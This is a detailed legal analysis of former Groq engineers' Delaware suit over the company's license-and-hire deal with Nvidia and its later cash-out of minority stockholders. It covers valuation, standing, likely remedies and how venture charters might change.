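The complaint alleges that Groq priced the minority's shares using a method that gave little or no value to the technology it had kept or to the continuing business. That sounds like a liquidation value, meaning the cash plus what the equipment would sell for, minus debts. Delaware appraisal law instead values the company as a going concern. In *Cavalier Oil v. Harnett* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder is entitled to a proportionate share of that value, without a discount for owning a small stake.

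A low value could still be correct for a going concern. Groq was losing its advantage in chips and needed hundreds of millions of dollars to fill its data centers with new chips. The directors can argue that Groq had hardly any business to value without the $650 million, and that the people who supplied the money were entitled to most of what it produced. The plaintiffs can reply that Groq had just received billions of dollars from Nvidia, and could have let every stockholder keep their stake by setting aside $650 million of that for its data centers and paying out slightly less.

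The directors could also argue that preferred investors had a right to be repaid first. If their right to about $3.3 billion still applied after the payout of the license money, a remaining business worth $2.5 billion would have belonged entirely to them, and common stock could have been worth nothing. That would be harsh for employees, since the same investors had already made a large profit. The defense depends on Groq's charter, which the company has not published, and on how the company classified the payouts.

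The board may have had a tax reason to prefer a low valuation. If Groq LLC is taxed as a partnership, federal law treats the conversion as a liquidation, and the old corporation owes tax as if it had sold its assets at market value. On assets worth $2.5 billion with a tax basis of zero, the tax at 21% would be $525 million. If the assets were worth close to nothing, the corporation would owe almost no tax. Groq has not said whether the LLC chose instead to be taxed as a corporation. A tax motive would be less damaging to the directors than a wish to squeeze out former engineers, but it wouldn't make the valuation accurate.

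### What the August valuation implies

The National Law Review describes the $3.5 billion as a post-money valuation, so Groq LLC was worth $3.15 billion before the August investment, or about $2.5 billion if the June investment is also subtracted. The $2.5 billion is a rough estimate of what the minority stockholders' old business was worth, assuming Groq LLC still held the June money in August as cash or equipment.

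A stockholder with 0.01% of Groq would have owned $250,000 of that business, about a fifth of the $1.34 million the same stake earned from the license fee after federal corporate tax. If the people bought out had together owned 20% of the company, they could have lost at most about $500 million.

Antena 3 reports that the August valuation was far above the price at which Groq bought out its stockholders, but does not give that price. Exame's *Groq levanta US$ 350 milhões* (2026) notes that Groq has not disclosed the June valuation either. The table shows what different June values for the old business would mean if the August figure is right, ignoring the terms of the preferred stock.

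| Value of the old business in June | Part of the company that $650 million bought | Worth of that part in August, before the new money | Underpayment to a holder of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $3.15 billion | $250,000 |
| $500 million | 57% | $1.78 billion | $200,000 |
| $1 billion | 39% | $1.24 billion | $150,000 |
| $2.5 billion | 21% | $650 million | $0 |

In the first row, the June investors made almost five times their money in eight weeks. All of that gain would have come from the old business, which they had received for free.

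A low price benefited a fund that stayed only if the fund's share of the company grew. A fund that owned 10% of the old company and bought 10% of the new one lost as much on its old shares as it gained on the new ones. The promise by Disruptive and Infinitum therefore matters, because the more shares the other investors declined to buy, the more of the new company those two could buy.

The low price also makes it important who was allowed to reinvest. Keeping a 0.01% stake would have cost $65,000, which someone who had just received over a million dollars could probably afford. If Groq offered former employees that chance on the same terms and with full information, the low price may not have hurt them, and their claim would be much weaker. Rooprai writes that "existing shareholders" would have the opportunity, but doesn't say whether that included small holders of common stock. The plaintiffs'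 account of funds with special financing rights suggests that the offer was not equal.

### Why $2.5 billion is not the fair price

The August valuation probably overstates the value of the common stock, because new investors usually buy preferred stock, which has better terms. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated that 135 large American startups were valued on average 48% above their fair value. If that average applied to Groq, the company was worth about $2.4 billion in August and the old business about $1.4 billion.

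Nvidia's last installment could reduce the estimate further. If that money belonged to the successor and not to the old stockholders, the August investors were paying partly for the right to collect it, and the business itself was worth closer to $1.5 billion before any adjustment for preferred terms. The bought-out stockholders' complaint would then be about their share of the installment instead.

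The investors who set the August price also had ties to Groq. Alex Davis chairs Groq and runs Disruptive, which led the round. Exame observes that he was therefore on both the company's side and the investors' side. Disruptive has put more than half a billion dollars into Groq. A high valuation made its June investment look better, and it had less to lose from overpaying than an outsider would, because it already owned part of the company. This makes the $3.5 billion weaker evidence of value. But Disruptive would have trouble making this argument itself, because it would have to explain why it accepted a price it thought was too high.

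Groq's prospects may have improved over the summer. The company's two announcements show fairly modest changes, apart from Nvidia's role.

| | June 22 | August 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 5 million | More than 6 million |
| Data centers | 13 | 13 |
| Planned capacity | Toward 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 | More than 200 megawatts in 2027 |
| Nvidia's role | Licensee and supplier of the LPX | Planned investor as well, with Groq certified as a cloud partner |

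An extra million developers would not turn a nearly worthless business into one worth over a billion dollars, but Nvidia's support might have added much more value. A cloud company needs a steady supply of Nvidia's chips, and other investors may be more willing to finance one that Nvidia backs. The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (2026) argues that the investment costs Nvidia very little and buys it a friendly, dependent supplier of computing capacity. Nvidia may therefore have been willing to accept a price that a purely financial investor would have refused.

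In an appraisal, the judge considers what people knew or could have known on the day of the conversion. If Nvidia didn't decide to invest until August, the minority had no claim to the increase. If Disruptive and Nvidia were already discussing the investment in June, the price should have reflected it, and the directors would have had to explain why they didn't tell the minority about the talks. Financing rounds usually take several weeks to negotiate, so the dates of the first messages about the August round could matter a great deal.

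Even with these deductions, the August round is good evidence against a value close to zero. It is much weaker evidence for $2.5 billion.

### The complaint about lost synergies

Serebrin and Rubin also say that the final payout ignored the technology's future potential and its synergies with Nvidia, meaning the extra value the two businesses have together, according to Tom's Hardware. Groq's chip design is worth more to Nvidia than it was to Groq because Nvidia can sell it with its GPUs to existing customers.

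Appraisal is a poor way to recover that value because Section 262 requires the court to exclude "any element of value arising from the accomplishment or expectation of" the transaction. For example, some investors asked for an appraisal after Hewlett-Packard bought the networking company Aruba in 2015 for $24.67 a share. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court set the fair value at $19.10, the deal price minus the synergies, which left those investors worse off than if they had taken the original offer.

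Groq's case is more complicated because its stockholders went through two transactions. The exclusion applies to value from the conversion and the buyout, while Nvidia's gains came from the license six months earlier. The financier Ronald Perelman's company bought 82% of the film processor Technicolor and began to reorganize it before buying out the remaining stockholders in 1983. In the litigation that followed, the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1996 that the appraisal should include the value of changes already under way between the purchase and the buyout.

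By the same reasoning, an appraisal of Groq could include benefits that Groq had obtained from Nvidia by the day of the buyout, such as early access to the LPX, but not Nvidia's profits from selling the LPX to others. Groq apparently had no right to royalties, and without one, those profits were not part of the company that the minority stockholders owned in June.

A fiduciary claim may recover more if it concerns the negotiation of the license. The court can then ask what a loyal negotiator would have obtained, and a buyer that expects large synergies will often share some of them to close a deal. In the case over the software company Mindbody, the Court of Chancery found in 2023 that the chief executive had favored one buyer, Vista, which paid $36.50 a share and would have paid $37.50. The court awarded stockholders the difference of $1 a share, and they did not have to show that Mindbody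 was worth $37.50 on its own. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling against the chief executive in 2024.

Serebrin and Rubin would need similar evidence that Nvidia would have paid Groq more than $17 billion. Proof that Nvidia will earn far more than that from the technology would not be enough, because a buyer has no duty to hand over its expected profit.

### What the failed search for buyers proves

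The directors can cite the 36 refusals to defend the buyout price. Those refusals came from twice as many parties as Paratek and its bank contacted, and from outside companies with no reason to favor Groq's investors. If none of those companies wanted the business at an attractive price, a low valuation of the minority's shares looks more reasonable.

*Jacobs v. Akademos* (2024) supports this argument. In that case, an online bookseller received a few expressions of interest, none above $10 million. A venture capital fund then bought out the other stockholders at a valuation of $12.5 million. The fund was willing to invest more only if it owned all the equity. Common stockholders received nothing because their shares had no value unless the company was worth more than $40 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that their stock was worth zero and that the deal was fair.

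Akademos, however, had offered buyers the whole company, whereas Groq offered them what remained after it had licensed its technology to the strongest company in the market and released the engineers. A buyer would also have inherited a tax bill of up to about $3.5 billion, unless Groq had set aside the money to pay it. The search is therefore almost no evidence of what Groq could have earned in December if it had approached the same 36 parties with its engineers still in place.

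The search for bidders is better evidence about the buyout, where the question is what the remaining business was worth without the chip team. Even there, its value as evidence depends on who ran the search and what they told the bidders. Disruptive and Infinitum had people on the board and later led the purchase of the new company. If those directors judged which offers were compelling, they were judging offers that competed with their own funds. If they also knew about plans with Nvidia that the bidders didn't, the bidders had reason to offer less than the business was worth to the funds.

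The funds' promise to cover the $650 million shows that they thought the business could succeed with new money, but not necessarily that the old business was valuable, because the company would hold the $650 million after they invested it. The offers that Groq turned down would be better evidence of the old business's value. A bid of $500 million might have seemed low to directors who had just closed a $17 billion license, but it would be very hard to reconcile with a valuation of almost nothing a few months later.

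## What the court can order and how later deals could change

The court will probably not undo the Nvidia deal, even if Serebrin and Rubin win. It is more likely to award money to the stockholders Groq bought out, and perhaps to make insiders return some of the benefits they received. The two engineers may have trouble suing over the license if they no longer own any part of Groq. Investors in other startups can write rules for license-and-hire deals into their contracts without waiting for a ruling.

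### The motion to dismiss

To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, the plaintiffs need to show only that a win is "reasonably conceivable" on the facts they allege. This standard is lower than the federal one, which requires a claim to be plausible. A claim that meets it can still fail for other reasons. In one report published by the Delaware Courts, seven counterclaims failed because they were derivative and the party bringing them lacked standing, the legal right to sue. Part of a claim that the company had violated Delaware's corporation statute survived.

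Derivative claims also face a stricter test. The plaintiffs must first ask the board to sue, or give specific reasons why at least half of its members could not decide impartially whether to sue.

Groq's charter probably protects its directors, which creates another hurdle for Serebrin and Rubin. The law firm Reed Smith describes a $700 million derivative suit that the court dismissed in June 2026, partly because the plaintiff had accused protected directors as a group. The plaintiff also blamed the defendants for harm that, according to the complaint, had happened before their conduct. Serebrin and Rubin could face the same timing problem with the funds' warrants and financing rights. If the funds first discussed those benefits in 2026, the benefits can't explain a low license fee in December 2025.

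In *Wei v. Levinson*, the case over Amazon's purchase of Zoox, Chancellor McCormick (2025) dismissed the claims about the sale process against the directors without conflicts and let the claims against the others continue. A similar ruling could keep Ross and the funds' representatives in the Groq case while releasing any independent directors.

Time limits should not be a problem for the engineers, who sued within ten months of the deal. Fiduciary claims normally expire after three years. Other Groq stockholders could run out of time if they ask for company records before suing. In July 2026, Vice Chancellor Will dismissed a derivative suit over the drug company Axsome and held that such a request does not necessarily pause the time limit, according to A&O Shearman.

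### Whether former stockholders can still sue over the license

*Lewis v. Anderson* (1984) is the main obstacle to the derivative claims. A stockholder of the oil company Conoco sued over severance agreements its board had given nine executives. Du Pont then bought Conoco. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the stockholder could no longer sue on Conoco's behalf, because the claim belonged to Conoco and had passed to its new owner. If Groq cashed out Serebrin and Rubin before they sued, the same reasoning applies to them.

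The court recognized two exceptions. A former stockholder can continue the lawsuit if the defendants carried out the merger fraudulently, merely to end it, or if the merger was only a reorganization that left the stockholder owning the same business. Groq's conversion might count as a reorganization for the funds that stayed, but it is unlikely to count as one for someone who received cash.

To use the fraud exception, the engineers would need evidence that Groq bought them out to stop them from suing. In another case before the Delaware Court of Chancery, the timing suggested such a motive, because the company merged into a New Jersey shell corporation after one of its owners started asking questions. Groq can point to a business reason for its restructuring, the need to raise $650 million.

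Class claims don't have this weakness, so the two sides will probably argue over which claims belong to stockholders directly. To decide that, Delaware courts ask who suffered the harm and who would receive any money recovered. Two cases about side payments show how fine the distinction can be.

In *Kramer v. Western Pacific* (1988), a stockholder complained that executives' stock options and severance pay had reduced what stockholders received from a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the claim was derivative. In *Parnes v. Bally* (1999), the casino company's chief executive had allegedly told every potential buyer that they would have to give him money and valuable Bally assets to get his consent. The same court let a former stockholder sue directly because the complaint alleged that these demands had made the price and the process unfair.

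The engineers' claim about the $3 billion stock pool resembles the one in *Parnes*, since they say Ross and others took less for their Groq shares in return for separate pay. But Bally's stockholders in that case gave up their shares in a merger, while Nvidia paid its license fee to Groq. If the fee was too low, Groq bore the loss, and its stockholders were harmed only through Groq. To make the claim direct, the engineers must persuade the court that the license and the payouts together were a sale of the company. Their Section 271 claim relies on much the same argument.

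A case involving Glean Tech Fund II shows what could happen if that argument fails. Investors challenged a foreclosure sale under Section 271 and accused fiduciaries of breaching their duties. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that every claim except the Section 271 claim was derivative, and it dismissed the derivative claims because the investors had neither asked the board to sue nor shown that asking would have been futile. It also rejected the Section 271 claim.

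| Claim | Likely kind | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groq held no advance vote | Class | The right to vote belongs to stockholders |
| The cash-out price was too low | Class | Groq paid the price directly to the people it bought out |
| Conflicts of interest lowered the license fee | Disputed | Groq received the fee, but the deal may have been a sale of the company in substance |
| The license caused avoidable corporate tax | Probably derivative | Groq owed the tax |
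| The funds received warrants and financing rights | Probably derivative, unless these made the cash-out unfair | The Delaware Supreme Court treated a similar complaint about diluted shares as derivative in 2021 |

The cash-out may give the engineers another way to raise the license claims. When a company ends its stockholders' ownership, they also lose the right to bring derivative claims, which may have been worth something. Former stockholders can challenge the buyout as unfair if they received nothing for those claims.

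In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates and other former investors in the cloud security company Fugue challenged its sale for about $120 million. The court ruled that they could challenge the sale directly and had stated viable claims against the directors, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website.

For this to work, the lost claim must be strong and large enough to affect the price, and the company's new owners must be unlikely to pursue it. Suppose Groq had a 30% chance of winning $1 billion from its directors. The claim would then have been worth $300 million, a significant addition to a remaining business worth at most about $2.5 billion. A 20% minority's share of the claim would have been $60 million. Groq LLC also seems unlikely to sue, because its chairman runs one of the funds that the engineers accuse.

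### Which remedies are realistic

Damages for the cash-out are the most realistic remedy. Globes reports that the engineers want the difference between what they received and the fair value of their shares. In a case about breach of fiduciary duty, a court can award that difference even to stockholders who never demanded appraisal.

A class that owned 20% of Groq could recover at most about $500 million on this claim. That is close to the class's share of the largest possible loss from the Nvidia stock pool, about $474 million, although the license was a much larger deal. If the court treated the claim over the pool as derivative, any recovery would go to Groq LLC, and former stockholders would normally get nothing from it.

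Disgorgement makes disloyal fiduciaries give up what they gained, even if nobody can prove a loss. The 1996 CERBCO case is a useful precedent because it also involved Section 271. A buyer wanted one of CERBCO's subsidiaries, but the brothers who controlled CERBCO tried to sell the buyer their own shares instead. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to award damages for the lost sale, because the brothers could lawfully have blocked it with their votes. It still made them give up the $75,000 they had received for signing a letter of intent.

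In the Groq case, disgorgement could require Ross or Madra to give up any stock they obtained in exchange for accepting a lower license fee. It should not cover ordinary pay for their work at Nvidia, so the court would have to separate the two.

A constructive trust would apply to particular property. For example, the court would order a defendant to hold Nvidia shares for the plaintiffs or hand them over. The four funds' warrants would be harder to reach because the funds are not defendants, and a court generally can't take property from someone outside the case. The plaintiffs could try to add the funds as defendants.

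Rescission would undo the deal. Groq would have to return $17 billion, most of which it has paid out to stockholders or owes in tax, and Nvidia would have to give up a license it used to build a product that is now in production. Nvidia is not a defendant, and no court would order the engineers to return to Groq. Courts do sometimes reverse a transfer of assets. The Court of Chancery ordered Stream TV's assets returned after the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the company in 2022, but those assets had gone to a company that Stream TV's creditors set up, and the dispute over them had begun almost at once.

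Rescissory damages are a payment that substitutes for undoing the deal. The court values what the plaintiffs gave up as of the date of judgment instead of the date of the deal. Suppose Groq bought out a holder of 0.01% for $50,000 when the stake was worth $150,000, and the stake would have grown to $400,000 by the time of judgment. Ordinary damages would be $100,000, and rescissory damages would be $350,000.

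Courts usually reserve this measure for serious disloyalty, since it makes defendants pay for gains that came after the wrong. The measure is more plausible for the cash-out than for the license. The stockholders would at least have kept their interests in Groq LLC if Groq had not bought them out, but nobody knows how Groq's chip business would have developed without Nvidia.

The engineers also want the court to shift the burden of proof to the defendants, who would then have to show that the deal was fair. That ruling would not bring in money by itself, but it would probably raise the price of a settlement.

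### Whether Nvidia could be liable

The plaintiffs have not sued Nvidia, and a June 2025 Delaware Supreme Court decision helps explain why. In 2016 the company now called TC Energy bought Columbia Pipeline for $25.50 a share. The Court of Chancery found that two Columbia executives had wanted a sale so they could retire with large payments. It also found that TC Energy had taken advantage of this while breaking an agreement that restricted its approaches to Columbia. The court held TC Energy liable for about $200 million.

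The Supreme Court reversed that judgment. It held that a buyer is liable for aiding a breach only if it actually knew, not just should have known, that the target's fiduciaries were breaching their duties and that its own conduct was wrongful. The court had already held in the 2024 Mindbody case that a buyer does not aid a breach merely by staying silent while the target gives its stockholders incomplete information.

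The allegations against Amazon in the Zoox case show how much a buyer can know without becoming liable. Amazon first offered $600 million. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, allegedly told Amazon "off the record" that if it offered enough to cover the roughly $1.07 billion due first to noteholders and preferred stockholders, she and a co-founder would do everything they could to make those investors accept. Amazon then agreed to pay $1.3 billion, on terms that included Amazon stock for both executives. Two weeks before the Columbia decision, McCormick dismissed the claim that Amazon had aided a breach.

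Nvidia's job offers to Ross and Madra are therefore not enough to support a claim against the company. The plaintiffs would need evidence such as a message showing that Nvidia offered Ross more stock in return for a smaller license fee and understood that he would hide this from Groq's board. If documents from the directors contain such evidence, the plaintiffs could still try to add Nvidia to the case.

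### What commentators expect from the case

The Financial Times saw the suit as possibly the first legal test of license-and-hire deals, according to Antena 3. Mogin Law argues in the National Law Review that the court's decision could matter well beyond Groq. The firm considers the August valuation the plaintiffs' strongest evidence that the price was too low.

Matt Levine agrees that the deal looks like a merger in substance, but doubts that outside stockholders lost much. If he is right, the plaintiffs might win and still receive only small damages. Later deals could then add a stockholder vote and keep almost the same financial terms.

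Dubin (2026), writing about what the suit means for venture capital exits, describes the $17 billion as paid in connection with both the license and the hiring of Groq employees. That description, like Nvidia's accounts, suggests that stockholders were paid partly for the team. It also supports the argument that the license and the hiring were a single deal.

These reactions come mainly from lawyers and journalists; scholars have had only two months to respond. The forecasts that follow are inferences from the law and earlier deals.

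### If the court dismisses the case

The effect of a dismissal on later deals would depend on the court's reason. If the court dismissed the license claims because the engineers no longer owned stock, boards still wouldn't know whether such a deal needs a vote. They might also conclude that buying out small stockholders soon after a deal reduces the risk of a lawsuit.

A ruling that a non-exclusive license is not a sale, lease or exchange would be much more useful to buyers. They could keep making very large deals without a vote, and they would avoid any term that made the license exclusive in practice. The plaintiffs could appeal, so cautious buyers might wait for the Delaware Supreme Court to rule.

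Boards would still have good reason to take the cheaper precautions. Even a $10 million fee for a fairness opinion would be about 0.06% of a $17 billion license fee. Investors who disliked the result would have to protect themselves by contract.

### If only the fiduciary claims survive

This is probably the most likely of the three outcomes, because the claim over the cash-out does not depend on Section 271 or on current ownership of Groq. The directors would have to hand over documents and testify, which often leads to a settlement. If the case settles, the court might never rule on how a board should handle a license-and-hire deal.

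A ruling that let the case continue would still probably lead boards to appoint an independent committee early and forbid executives to discuss jobs with the buyer until the license fee was settled. The committee would need real authority. Zoox's board paid each of the three directors on its committee $20,000 a month but gave the committee no specific powers.

According to O'Melveny's *The Challenges of "Intermediate" M&A Transactions for Venture-Backed Companies* (2025), the Zoox decision is especially relevant to startups, because their investors often have different incentives and founders may care more about their vision than about the price.

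A committee might also ask for royalties, so that stockholders could share in the buyer's later profits. Nvidia would probably resist. In 2020 it offered to invest $400 million in Zoox as part of a deal in which each company would license the other's technology without royalties. Zoox asked for royalties, and Nvidia rejected its terms in less than two hours. Zoox's executives quickly dropped the demand, but its board worried that a royalty-free license would make it harder to raise money or sell the company later. Groq's board had the same reason to consider how a license would affect the value of the remaining company.

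Buyers might set the license fee before deciding how much to offer employees, or let the committee approve how the money is split. A formula agreed in advance would make it harder for executives to take too large a share. For example, a rule could limit employees' stock to 10% of the total and send the rest to the company. In the $20 billion deal, that limit would have moved $1 billion from Groq's employees to the license fee. A shareholder with 0.01% of Groq would have gained about $79,000 after corporate tax.

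Even a simple formula can be disputed. Zoox planned to pay its employees up to 15% of the first $1 billion from a sale, but its directors and investors disagreed about who should bear the cost. One large investor stood to receive between $230 million and $261 million, depending on the answer. A cap can also hurt the investors it protects, because if the engineers refuse to move for less, the buyer has to pay more in total or give up the deal.

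Many boards would also seek approval from disinterested stockholders, since Delaware's 2025 amendments make an informed vote so valuable as a defense.

### If the court rules that Section 271 applied

A stockholder vote before closing would become standard for any license-and-hire deal that takes most of a Delaware startup's value. Buyers would refuse to pay until holders of a majority of the voting stock had approved. A few large investors could often give that approval by written consent, so the delay alone would stop few deals.

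The effect on prices would probably be small. Stockholders can reject an offer, but they can't stop the engineers from leaving, so the buyer may hire the best people anyway and do without the license. That threat is weaker when the buyer needs the company's patents and designs, as Nvidia did.

Some buyers would redesign their deals to avoid the vote. They could leave a larger working business behind, license only part of the technology, or hire a smaller team. Others might prefer an ordinary purchase, because a license that needs a stockholder vote loses one of its advantages and still exposes the seller to corporate tax. The main reason to choose a license would then be to avoid merger review. A ruling that the license was in substance a sale would not bind the antitrust agencies, but they would cite it.

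The number of deals might therefore fall, though some would only take another form. Struggling small startups could suffer most, because a buyer that wants ten engineers may not wait for investors to agree.

Delaware's legislature could override the ruling. It has changed the rules on asset sales after court decisions before, and it passed its 2025 amendments within about five weeks of their introduction. Companies could also avoid the ruling by incorporating in another state.

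California law would be an unreliable replacement, even for companies based there. The National Venture Capital Association's model charter, *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, warns that California may require a separate vote by each class of stock on a sale, and a fairness opinion for some deals with interested parties. But the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2005 that California's voting rules don't apply to a Delaware corporation.

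### How charters could settle the matter

Startup investors have argued for years about who should receive the value of a team. Fortune (2012) reported that some venture capitalists wanted stock grants to founders departing in acqui-hires to be counted as part of the purchase price and divided among all stockholders. A company's charter can settle such questions before a buyer appears.

The usual tool is the "deemed liquidation event", a transaction that the charter treats like the end of the company, so preferred stockholders must be paid first. The September 2023 text of the NVCA charter counts as such an event the "sale, lease, transfer, exclusive license or other disposition" of substantially all the assets, in one transaction or several related ones.

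That wording is broader than Section 271, and an investor could argue that a license combined with mass hiring is an "other disposition". But a company can answer that the list mentions only exclusive licenses. According to a footnote, the charter can strengthen the definition by naming important assets, such as intellectual property, and by referring to the company's "business or assets". The second change would be more useful against a license-and-hire deal, because a team that designs chips is easier to describe as part of a business than as an asset.

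NVCA revised its model charter in October 2025, more than a year after the first large license-and-hire deals. The summary of changes in NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* covers market terms, new rules on foreign investment and data, and financing in installments, but does not mention these deals. Foley's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes a new option that takes away the preferred stock of an investor who fails to pay a promised installment. NVCA's lawyers review the documents about once a year, so they could respond to Groq fairly soon.

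Some companies have apparently already written charters that cover such deals. EquityZen's *The Death of the "Backdoor" Exit* (2026) describes charters that treat a license of core technology as a sale if the chief executive and main engineers join the licensee. Others give preferred stockholders a separate vote when staff would receive more than a set percentage of the proceeds, such as 20%, counting pay for future work. EquityZen, which runs a marketplace for private company shares, names none of the companies, so it is hard to tell how common these clauses are.

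The first clause would clearly have covered Groq's deal, but the 20% limit would not have, because the Nvidia stock pool was 15% of the total.

Both clauses mainly protect investors with preferred stock, and they could make employees worse off. Suppose investors put $500 million into a startup and own 70% of it, and the startup receives $400 million for a license. If the startup pays that as a dividend under the model charter, the investors get $280 million and common stockholders get $120 million. If the license counts as a liquidation event, the investors get all $400 million.

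In a deal as large as Groq's, a broader definition would hardly have changed how the license fee was divided, because preferred stockholders would have received more by sharing equally with everyone else. But it could have mattered in the cash-out, because investors who had already taken their full liquidation payment would have had trouble claiming priority in what was left.

Employees would benefit more from a general rule against getting around the charter's protections. Some charters contain such a rule, called a "no impairment" clause, but the NVCA model charter deliberately omits it as dangerous, partly because unhappy minority investors could use it as a basis for lawsuits.

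Specific clauses also need careful drafting. In the $700 million case that Reed Smith describes, a claim to a right of first refusal failed partly because the parties left the relevant schedule blank.

### Agreements not to sue

Contracts can also take away stockholders' rights. Many startups have a "drag-along" agreement, under which stockholders promise to support a sale that the board and certain investors approve. Some of these agreements include a promise not to sue over the sale.

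New Enterprise Associates had made such a promise before it sued over Fugue. In a separate decision in May 2023, Vice Chancellor Laster held that stockholders can agree in advance not to bring fiduciary claims if the promise covers a specific kind of transaction and is reasonable in the circumstances. Relevant facts include how clear the wording was, whether the stockholder understood it and could have refused, and what the stockholder received in return. The promise can't protect fiduciaries who intentionally harm the company or its stockholders, so the case continued on the allegations of bad faith.

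The promise is easiest to enforce against a large venture capital firm with its own lawyers. An engineer who had to sign a standard form to receive shares has a much better argument that the promise was unreasonable. If Serebrin and Rubin signed such a form, they could also rely on their allegation that Ross and others knowingly put their own pay ahead of stockholders' interests.

Groq would have trouble using such a promise to defend the license, because standard drag-along agreements apply to a sale of the company or a deemed liquidation event, and Groq maintains that it only licensed its technology. It could more easily use the promise to defend the later conversion and cash-out, if those steps met the agreement's conditions.
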